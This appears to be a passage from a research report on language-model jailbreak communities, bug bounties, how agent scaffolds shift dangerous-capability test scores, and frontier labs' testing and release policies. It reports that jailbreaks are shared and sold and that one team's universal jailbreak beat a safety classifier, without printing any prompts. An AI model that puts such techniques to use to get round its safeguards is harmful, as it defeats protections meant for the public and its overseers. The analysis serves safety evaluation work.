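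Schulz and Wagner's *Outlaw Community Innovations* (2008) surveyed 2,256 members of two online groups that modified Microsoft's Xbox game console. About 20% had written or changed software for it, and the others only used what those members made. Having fun hacking was an important reason for 78% of the innovators and 63% of the others. Playing pirated games was important to 58% of the innovators and 66% of the others. Respondents owned 53 games on average, of which only 13 were originals. But almost 95% had installed a free, user-written media player that did far more than Microsoft's own software. The survey ran on the groups' websites in spring 2005, so it probably over-represents keen members.

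These users first disabled a lock, and some then wrote programs that gave the console new functions. Early iPhone owners similarly removed Apple's restrictions to run programs it hadn't approved, and they already called this jailbreaking. Apple met part of the demand in July 2008 by opening its own store for outside programs.

### The first year of jailbreaking

The most detailed studies of people who jailbreak language models cover late 2022 and 2023. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those most active in public discussions. The interviewees included researchers at Microsoft and Google, students, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. One described the core of the community as "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter," who improvised on one another's ideas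 in group chats.

Most interviewees jailbroke models in their own time, for fun or out of curiosity. Many were also worried about the technology and wanted to show the public that developers had less control over their models than they claimed. A few hoped it would get them a job. The interviewees said they meant no harm, but people with criminal aims would be unlikely to post openly or agree to an interview, so the sample probably missed them.

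For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, shared by 803 accounts. Most of the accounts (79%) shared only one jailbreak, but 28 shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific account posted 36 over about eight months.

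Far more people read jailbreak prompts than wrote them. One Reddit jailbreaking group had about 13,500 members, but Shen and colleagues found prompts from only 183 accounts there, or 1.4%. The true share is probably somewhat higher because they could only extract prompts posted in a standard format.

Most jailbreaks disappeared quickly. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 clusters of similar text, which they call communities. Small clusters made up 91% of the total, and in a typical one, two accounts shared versions of a prompt over 42 days. The 11 largest lasted an average of 208 days and involved 24 accounts each. One of the most effective prompts was online for more than 240 days.

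### When sharing destroys the innovation

Developers can gain when a lab copies an ordinary agent workflow. But a lab that learns of a jailbreak will try to block it, so anyone who wants to keep using one has a reason to hide it.

Shen and colleagues found that some Discord users asked others not to post prompts publicly in case the labs noticed. One cluster of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, whereas jailbreaks typically reached websites 23 days after they first appeared on either platform. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly published at once, because they wanted attention for the weakness or for themselves and had little use for the forbidden answers. Whether jailbreakers freely reveal their methods therefore depends on their motive, and studies of public posts will miss those with the most reason to keep their methods secret.

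Jailbreaks are also sold. From September 2023, websites carried more than 75% of the new jailbreaks in the sample, and some users packaged a prompt and a model together as a service. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that 212 jailbreaking services ran on only eight underlying services.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

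Trying to get round a chatbot's refusal is now common. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, including 32% of the men and 16% of the women. Their reasons were entertainment, testing the limits and wanting the information, in about equal numbers. The survey dates from June and July 2024, and its definition of jailbreaking is broad enough to include one respondent who had asked for something harmless and been misunderstood. Few of these people belong to a jailbreak community in any meaningful sense.

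Jailbreaks shared in online communities seem to work less often than they used to. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found an average success rate of 68.5% on GPT-3.5. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across several platforms and found 42.9% of them first on Discord. Jailbreaks from Discord succeeded in 2.8% of tests, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. Much of this drop may reflect differences in the tests, since Shen and colleagues used different questions and picked their 55 prompts from the largest clusters. Even without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of their supposedly forbidden questions, which included requests for legal and financial advice.

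Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, argue that there is no escalating arms race. They drew about 104,000 conversations from 2.2 million and found that attempted jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. In the only dataset that covered a long enough period, users' attempts did not become more complex over time, while the models' replies became less toxic after an update in June 2023.

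Their definition of a jailbreak makes this weak evidence about the communities. They counted a conversation as an attempt whenever the user's messages were toxic, whatever the user intended. This includes users who merely swear at a chatbot and excludes polite requests for dangerous information. Shen and colleagues, who looked only at prompts that users had labelled as jailbreaks, found that these were 1.5 times as long as other prompts and grew longer during 2023. Casual attempts may have stayed simple while a small group of enthusiasts produced more elaborate ones.

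### How companies respond

Flowers describes five ways in which companies respond to outlaw users. AI labs have used most of them.

| Response | Earlier case | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Sony followed the Aibo programmer's work | Anthropic asks for reports of jailbreaks seen on public forums |
| Attack | Record companies sued Napster, the music-sharing service | Labs mostly use technical fixes, such as OpenAI's update of November 2023 |
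| Adapt | Apple sold legal downloads after Napster had shown the demand | Little scope, because labs want to keep the refusals |
| Influence | Sony published tools for programming Aibo | Bug bounties set the targets and the rules |
| Absorb | The games company Valve hired the lead author of a popular user-made game | Labs pay outsiders to test their models |

A lab can protect a model it hosts against many jailbreaks by updating it. After the November 2023 update, 39 of the 55 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time, though the protection was incomplete.

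A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a fault and report it privately. Anthropic had been running an invitation-only bounty for its released models with HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes. In August 2024 Anthropic announced another, for a safety system it had not yet released, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on many different forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. None of them got the detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions that were needed to win, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

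A public challenge followed, running from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and one passed every level with a universal jailbreak. The two results don't show that an open crowd is better at finding jailbreaks than an invited one, because the questions had changed and the invited group had attacked a prototype.

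Anthropic then went back to invited testers. In spring 2025 it offered them a bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, according to Plushcap's summary of Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic moved the participants to a new scheme for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, according to the original announcement. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological threats found on public forums.

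This testing is cheap for the lab. The February prizes come to less than 20 cents per chat interaction, and most participants won nothing. If one person had won the top reward in the first bounty, Anthropic would have paid about $5 for each hour of work. Fun and reputation partly compensate participants, as they did the Xbox hackers. Labs also pay some testers directly. OpenAI began recruiting a network of paid outside experts in September 2023, and several of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed already tested models for a living.

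A prize doesn't always keep a weakness secret. In 2000, a music industry consortium offered $10,000 to anyone who could defeat its copy protection, on condition that winners signed a non-disclosure agreement. A group of academics said they had succeeded, and published their methods. A bounty is also unlikely to attract people who make money from a jailbreak or need it to stay unpatched.

### More access or more ability

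A jailbreak is like removing the Xbox's lock without adding the media player. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the answers can draw only on what the model already knows and can do.

A jailbreak can still raise measured performance a great deal. Suppose an agent could complete 40 of 100 security tasks but refuses to attempt 30 of those 40, so it scores 10. A perfect jailbreak would raise the score to 40, a larger gain than almost any scaffold produced in the experiments described earlier, but getting from 40 to 45 would take a better scaffold or a better model. As labs train more capable models, the same jailbreak gives access to more capability. The labs therefore set the upper limit on what agents can do, even when outsiders determine how much of that capability people can use.

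Real jailbreaks may fall short of that limit. Shen and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the model answered the question, whether or not the answer was correct or useful. Some jailbreaks even made models refuse harmless requests they would otherwise have answered. And a jailbreak is unnecessary if a model doesn't refuse. Dolly, an open-weight model that Databricks released in 2023, answered 86% of the forbidden questions without one.

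The best evidence on whether any of this helps criminals comes from Hughes and colleagues, who searched discussions on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025. They found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI or related terms and read about 3,200 of them closely. Sellers advertised jailbroken models and models supposedly retrained for crime, and many users asked for free access, but hardly anyone discussed whether these products were useful. People mostly adopted ordinary commercial tools. Those who could already program used them for routine coding, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. AI made more difference to work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts.

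Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that the labs' safeguards limit harm. But forum posts are a poor guide to what skilled or well-funded groups do in private, and the study leaves out organised crime and governments. Jailbreakers generally add no ability to a model, but retraining may be an exception, since an open-weight model can learn new skills from specialist data. The advertisements on these forums are not evidence that anyone has done this.

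Interest may also have changed since then. When the researchers extended their data to July 2026, they found that the number of threads mentioning Claude rose rapidly early that year. Almost all the other studies concern chatbots that answer questions, so they provide little evidence about what a jailbroken agent could do over hours of work with tools.

### Whether labs heard of weaknesses from outsiders first

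Inie and colleagues report that outsiders published weaknesses within hours of each major release in late 2022. A few enthusiasts kept collections of jailbreaks, which the developers consulted. One professional tester said the team began with an academic method, then started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for months.

This shows that professionals learned from amateurs, but not how often the amateurs were first. A lab may know of a weakness before release and decide that it is too minor or too expensive to fix, just as the library suppliers knew of needs they had not met. A jailbreak that stays online for 240 days does not prove that the lab was unaware of it, either. To find out who was first, researchers would need to compare the date of each public jailbreak with the lab's internal test records, and no published study has done so.

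Bounties provide clearer cases, because the lab has already tested the system and pays only for what still gets through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that the system behind the February 2025 challenge had cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Within a week, one team still found a single method that passed all eight levels.

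## What this means for testing models before release

Before a frontier lab releases a new model, it tests whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer system. The testers can use only the scaffolds they have at the time, but people will run the model for months or years in scaffolds built later. A test result can go out of date within weeks, as it did when Greenblatt's scaffold raised GPT-4o's score on ARC-AGI-1 about a month after the model's release.

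A scaffold with a short lead time hardly affects the pace of progress, because a newer model soon overtakes it. It can still matter a great deal for safety. The lab chose the old model's safeguards based on its pre-release test, and customers can often keep using that model after its successor arrives. If a new scaffold lifts the old model over a danger threshold, people can use a dangerous model with safeguards designed for a less capable one until somebody notices.

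### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is evaluators' term for trying to get the best performance a model can give. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they measure and the score the model could reach with more effort. Nobody can observe the whole gap, because nobody knows the best possible scaffold. But evaluators can compare several scaffolds, and the difference between the lowest and highest scores is how much they would have missed by using only the worst one.

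Starace (2026) made this comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, giving five models three attempts at each of 139 questions that require browsing and other tools. The first scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor that carried out each step and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before it could use any tools. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold in percentage points.

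| Model | 53 easier questions | 86 harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The largest figure, 28 points for Opus, is one of the least certain. A software fault in the connection to Anthropic's service interrupted about a fifth of Opus's attempts at the harder questions in the two planning scaffolds, and the table leaves those attempts out. The 28-point figure assumes Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it would have failed all of them, the gap is 14 points.

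The ReAct loop also had different tools (a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), so the loop's design may not explain the difference. The cause matters less for a safety test, because a user can change the tools as easily as the loop.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models fitted that prediction on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. In contrast, most of the earlier evidence on coding showed gains shrinking as models improved. All five models ran with reasoning switched off, which probably made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

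### Sorting failures into three kinds

Comparing finished scaffolds doesn't tell an evaluator what a better one could achieve. METR (2024) published guidance on how to judge this from an agent's failures. Evaluators begin with the best scaffold they have, improve it on a set of practice tasks, and then run it on separate test tasks. They sort the failures into three kinds:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, or a bug that cuts off part of the instructions. Evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success.
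- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to remove such failures on the practice tasks, but let them stand in the final test.
- A tradeoff is easy to fix on one task, but the fix would cause trouble on others. An agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, for example. Evaluators can patch these failures during the test, or do their best on the practice tasks and accept what remains.

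How testers treat refusals can greatly change a score. This procedure would quadruple the score of the agent in the earlier example, which refused most of the security tasks it could have done.

Whether a failure counts as real or spurious can change as people invent new scaffolds. METR's examples of real failures include the difficulty of fitting everything an agent needs for a long task into its context window. An evaluator who followed the guidance correctly in 2024 would have left those failures in the score. The following year, Huntley's loop provided a simple way around the problem for some kinds of work.

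METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. It also suggested that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that another team later try to prove them wrong. After a model's public release, many outside teams in effect do this at no cost to the lab, at least for harmless tasks of a similar kind. Labs could estimate how large their errors usually are by comparing their past declarations with the best public scaffolds that appeared afterwards.

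### The safety margin

Even a thorough test can't include a scaffold that doesn't exist yet, so evaluators add a safety margin. In a companion report, METR (2024) says the margin should cover improvements that the developer makes before the next evaluation, and improvements by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the model. The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the model's score, *m*, with the best available scaffold.
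2. Estimate how much the score could improve before the next test. Call this *g*.
3. Compare *m* + *g* with the danger threshold, *T*. If the sum reaches *T*, treat the model as though it had already crossed the threshold.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the evaluators consider a model dangerous if it can complete 60. The table applies gains of 4 and 28 points, which are close to the smallest and largest that Starace found.

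| Measured score | After a 4-point gain | After a 28-point gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29 | 53 | Below the threshold with either estimate |
| 45 | 49 | 73 | Depends on the estimate |
| 58 | 62 | 86 | Above the threshold with either estimate |

Without a margin, all three models would pass. With a margin, the first model passes even if scaffolds improve a lot, and the third fails even if they improve very little. The estimate of scaffold improvement changes the decision only for models scoring from 32 to 55, so evaluators need a careful forecast for those models and only a rough one for the rest.

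The right margin also depends on which scaffolds the evaluators have already tried. A 28-point margin would suit evaluators who had run only the weakest of Starace's scaffolds. Those who had run all three would already have the higher score and need a margin only for scaffolds invented later. If the model that scored 45 reached 65 in a second scaffold, the evaluators would know without a forecast that it had crossed the threshold. If it reached only 47, they would have some reason to choose a smaller margin.

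Evaluators would have to allow separately for chance variation in scores. A score of 45 on 100 independent tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, which is already larger than a 4-point margin.

The second step is the hardest. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tries to predict improvements from tools, scaffolds and further training, using the compute-equivalent gains described earlier, but warns that the work contains a lot of guesswork. Past gains from scaffolds are little help because they have differed so much between tasks. A forecaster who averaged the coding experiments of 2026 would have predicted a gain of a few points and missed the result on ARC-AGI-3.

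### What the written rules require

The main written rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025 and 2026 versions), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. In the table, effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

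| Rules | Scaffolds in the test | Allowance for later improvement | When to assess again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Those a realistic attacker could use | Some headroom and an informal forecast | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better elicitation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No rule | No set margin | A risk report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The best available | Treats the result as a lower bound | As techniques change, with no fixed interval |
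| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Those that suit the threat | Alert thresholds that give early warning | When a new version is much more capable, or more often if progress is fast |
| EU Code, July 2025 | State of the art, matched to likely misusers | A safety margin of no set size | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |

Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer between a model and a danger threshold, and called for new tests after three months of improvements in elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval to six months, because frequent testing had taken time away from running more thorough tests and developing better methods.

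The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy still had detailed rules on elicitation. Anthropic committed to testing models without their safety training, since an attacker might jailbreak or steal one, and to considering the scaffolds, further training and expert prompting that a moderately resourced group could use. The version in force from July 2026 has no such rules in its main text. It requires regular reports on the risks of all publicly deployed models, with evidence about their capabilities. Anthropic could retest older models in new scaffolds for each report, but the policy doesn't require this or specify which scaffolds the next test will use.

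In its framework, OpenAI calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It promises to watch for new techniques, which would include a strong public scaffold, and to reassess its evaluations as needed, but its own staff decide when to act. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

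Some of OpenAI's thresholds already assume a scaffold. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber capability. It explained this as an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. A later scaffold therefore can't move Astra into a higher category of cyber risk. For that risk, the question is now whether the safeguards work, but a margin for later scaffolds still matters for other risks.

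Google DeepMind's alert thresholds come closest to the calculation above. They are meant to warn that a model may reach a danger level before the next full assessment. In the example with a threshold of 60, an expected gain of 15 points would put the alert at 45. Google DeepMind can also move the alert or test more often if progress speeds up.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put far more effort into elicitation than it puts into testing, and says evaluations should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than a frontier lab does. That is plausible for ordinary programming, where the labs' own engineers are demanding users. But Google DeepMind's rule for repeating a full assessment after release depends on changes to the model, so a new public scaffold would not trigger it. The company would have to learn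 of the scaffold through its general monitoring. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework more broadly for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

The EU Code has the most explicit standard for elicitation. Signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art techniques, which can include scaffolds, tools, further training and more computing power at the time of use. Their testing has to match the abilities of people likely to misuse the model and the conditions in which customers will use it. Their safety margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment and for the possibility that the tests missed some of the model's capabilities. When an outsider publishes a better scaffold, the standard rises for every signatory's next evaluation. OpenAI (2026) has published a document on how its practices align with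 the Code and with Californian law.

Other companies' rules are less complete. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies address how often to evaluate models. Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA also have safety policies but are not on that list.

### What evaluators do in practice

METR built a margin into its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. It measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then projected how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months. The projection combined many resampled estimates of the model's horizon and of past growth, and allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model internally 60 days before the release. METR used a figure near the top of the resulting range, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

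The projection is about five times the measured horizon. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the two dangers it was studying: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold and AI that can keep itself running independently of humans. It therefore judged that further development along the existing trend carried low risk.

This margin covers the combined effect of better models and better scaffolds, because METR based it on the trend in its own past measurements. It wouldn't cover a scaffold that suddenly did much better than the trend, and METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend caused by a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing. METR might also have trouble confirming the worst case with its tests. When it combined the best result any agent had achieved on each task, it got a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven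 faulty tasks. A model with a 13-hour horizon would be close to the limit of what the test could measure.

METR also checked whether a different scaffold would have changed the result. The model's estimated horizon was below an hour in OpenAI's own Codex, and a simple scaffold that summarised long conversations also appeared to do worse than METR's. The comparison was rough because the tasks were not exactly the same, but it does show that a lab's commercial scaffold can be a poor choice for a safety test. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different ways of working.

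METR relied partly on OpenAI to learn about better elicitation methods. OpenAI stated that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this or the company's other assurances. OpenAI also reviewed and approved the published report. Neither its disclosures nor its review would reveal a technique that only outsiders knew.

A small token budget can make a model seem less capable than it is, just as a weak scaffold can. METR allowed 32 million tokens for each attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. But when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had agents attack simulated company networks in 2026, their performance kept rising as the budget grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a budget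 sufficient for software tasks will be enough for a long cyberattack.

The Institute also develops Inspect, the open-source evaluation software that Starace used. Inspect's companion package includes a ready-made ReAct scaffold for GAIA. With Opus, this scaffold was the best of the three on the easier questions (83%) and the worst on the harder ones. An evaluator who tried it first on easy questions would have had no reason to look for another, and would have underestimated the model on the harder ones.

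### Disclosure, several scaffolds and retesting

The simplest proposal is for evaluators to publish the scaffold along with the score. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say that comparisons between models on long tasks are invalid without this information. They accept a comparison if evaluators run every model in the same scaffold, or if they vary both the model and the scaffold and report how much each contributes and how often the ranking changes.

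Their evidence includes SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a common scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. They conclude that on long tasks the scaffold often matters as much as the choice among comparable models, or more. The comparison favours their conclusion because it uses a scaffold change known to have a large effect and models that happened to score close together. On the newer version of the same test, the choice of model mattered much more than the scaffold. The case for disclosing the scaffold holds whichever result is typical, because a reader who doesn't know the scaffold can't tell which situation applies.

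Testing every model with the same scaffold suits a leaderboard, which should treat all models alike. It suits a safety test less well, because a safety test should find the most each model can do, and that may require a different scaffold for each. A model's leaderboard and safety test scores can therefore differ for good reasons.

A lab loses little by disclosing a scaffold that is already public. It may be reluctant to reveal a commercial one, and publishing a scaffold tuned for cyberattacks could help attackers. In either case, the lab could give the details to outside evaluators or regulators, and tell the public how many scaffolds it tried, how long it spent on them and what token budget it allowed.

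Reporting scores for several model-scaffold pairs costs more. Starace's design required 6,255 attempts for 15 pairs. But adding a single pair can be cheap. Running Gemini three times through the 86 harder questions in the planning scaffold cost about $50, judging by its accuracy and its cost per correct answer. Starace argues that testing a model in even one other scaffold can show whether its score depends heavily on the scaffold.

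Dangerous-capability tests can cost far more to run. If an agent used METR's full budget on each of the 170 tasks, one pass would take about 5.4 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $5,440. Staff time is likely to cost more, because people have to adapt the scaffold and read the failed attempts. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study.

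Evaluators could reduce this work with the automatic searches described earlier, since many already have the graded tasks that such a search needs. They could run a search before release, using separate tasks for the final score, to measure some of the improvement they now have to forecast.

The remaining proposal is to test again after release, either on a schedule or when a strong public scaffold appears. A schedule is easy to audit but can miss a scaffold that comes out the day after a test. Testing in response to new scaffolds is quicker but needs a rule for which ones to test, because people publish far more than anyone could evaluate. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval suggests that testing too often can make each test worse.

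A lab could use a small first check to decide when to repeat a dangerous-capability test. Suppose it has allowed a margin of 10 points for later improvements. When a new scaffold becomes popular, the lab runs it on harmless tasks that need similar skills. A gain of 4 points is within the margin, but if the gain is 15, the lab repeats the dangerous-capability test. A scaffold might help with harmful tasks and not with the harmless substitutes, so the lab would still need a scheduled test as well. After a bad result, the lab can add safeguards to a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

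### Whether small gains make this unnecessary

A lab could object that this effort addresses a minor problem. In most of the controlled programming experiments, switching between two well-made scaffolds changed the score by only a few points. METR also finds that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on its software tests, so those tests may already overstate the danger. And a lab that added a 28-point margin to every score would impose strict safeguards on many harmless models.

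The objection is strong for software repair but weaker for dangerous tasks. Labs and outsiders have spent years improving coding scaffolds, so an evaluator who picks a good one probably gets most of the available gain. Few people have worked openly on scaffolds for attacking networks or planning laboratory work, so first attempts may leave more room for improvement. In the one direct comparison on writing exploits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 16 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenCode.

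Average differences also understate what a determined attacker can do. In that study, someone who tried both scaffolds on every task would have solved 53% of them, compared with 44% with the better scaffold alone. Part of that increase comes from the second attempt, which would help even with the same scaffold. An attacker can make many attempts with many scaffolds and needs only one to work, provided that failures don't raise an alarm.

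Scaffolds won't necessarily make a large difference to every dangerous task. Someone trying to produce a biological weapon, for example, needs materials, equipment and practical skill that no scaffold supplies. But the evidence is too limited to assume that the gain of a few points seen in software repair also applies to dangerous tasks, so evaluators would do better to measure the gain on those tasks directly. They can save most of that effort for models near a threshold.

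## Release decisions and control over access

A lab that hosts a model keeps control over every agent that runs on it, but loses that control if it publishes the weights. The form of release therefore determines what a lab can still do when outsiders build a scaffold that the lab's tests didn't cover.

### What a lab can still change

A lab that hosts a model can influence outside scaffolds in several ways. Its terms of use specify which software may connect, and checks on its servers can enforce them. Its prices determine which long runs are worth paying for. It can also ban a user's account or retire a model for everyone. Retiring a model sets back developers who have tuned their prompts and tools to it, because a scaffold that suits one model sometimes works badly with the next.

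Anthropic used most of these powers in 2026, in a dispute over subscriptions. It charges a fixed monthly price for a Claude subscription but bills by the token for use of its API, the interface for developers. Community scaffolds such as OpenCode had been running on subscriptions. VentureBeat reported that they did this by identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

On 9 January, Anthropic blocked third-party tools from using Claude subscriptions. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's account, says that OpenCode, Cline, OpenClaw and other tools stopped working overnight, without notice. An Anthropic employee gave technical instability as the main reason. The company also banned some accounts by mistake but soon lifted all the bans it knew of, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). In February, it added the rule to its terms, according to The Technology Express'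 *Anthropic Blocks Third-Party Tools From Using Claude Subscriptions*.

Anthropic announced a further limit on 3 April, so some people were apparently still running OpenClaw on subscriptions. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes an email telling customers that from 4 April subscriptions would no longer cover such tools, which put "an outsized strain on our systems." (The Decoder gives the date as 5 April.) People could still use Claude in OpenClaw by paying through the API or a new pay-as-you-go option, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Subscribers also received a one-time credit worth a month's fee.

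The Next Web (2026) reported that some heavy users faced costs up to 50 times higher because of the change. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* put the new cost of its writer's daily use of the agent, for coding and paperwork, at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month.

Anthropic's argument about capacity is plausible, since an agent that runs all day uses far more computing power than a person typing questions, and a flat fee doesn't rise with use. But Claude Code remained part of the subscription, so the change also gave customers a financial reason to drop competing scaffolds. The public evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered. OpenClaw's creator called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, but he had an interest too, because he had joined OpenAI in February.

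Anthropic partly reversed course within six weeks. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported on 14 May that paid plans would again support outside tools, with a separate monthly credit to pay for them. Meanwhile, OpenAI was using the limits to attract Anthropic's heaviest users to Codex.

### Scaffolds that switch models

A community scaffold that works with several companies' models can survive a limit like this. Anthropic's January block stopped people from using Claude cheaply in OpenCode, but they could still use OpenCode with other companies' models. Soon after the block, OpenCode released a version that ran on ChatGPT subscriptions, with OpenAI's help.

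This protection depends on competition between labs. If running agents all day costs every lab more than a flat fee brings in, they will all have reason to charge by use, and switching will save users little. Switching also doesn't help someone who needs an ability that only one lab's model has.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains that once a model's weights are public, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. Users can often also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Public weights also benefit honest users, because no provider can change or retire the model they rely on.

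The disadvantage of open-weight models is that they are less capable than the best closed ones. To measure the gap, researchers find the earliest closed model that scored about as well as a given open-weight model and count the time between the two releases. For example, GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On AISI's short security tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

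CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same model. Epoch AI has tracked the gap with indices that combine many tests, in *Open-weight models* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dated 3 December 2026.

| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
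|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
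| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, but Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range, and the two used different tests. All of these figures also measure the gap from public release dates. A lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so the labs' real lead is longer.

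Some scaffolds can make up for a gap of a few months between open-weight and closed models. In 2024, for instance, Agentless's advantage over SWE-agent was equivalent to four or five months of model progress. An open-weight model in a scaffold that good could match the newest closed model in a plain one, until someone put the closed model in the same scaffold.

Open-weight models can also be cheap enough for scaffolds that make many attempts. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, although DeepSeek's model made less progress in each.

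### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic says in the model's system card that it decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. It was particularly concerned about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

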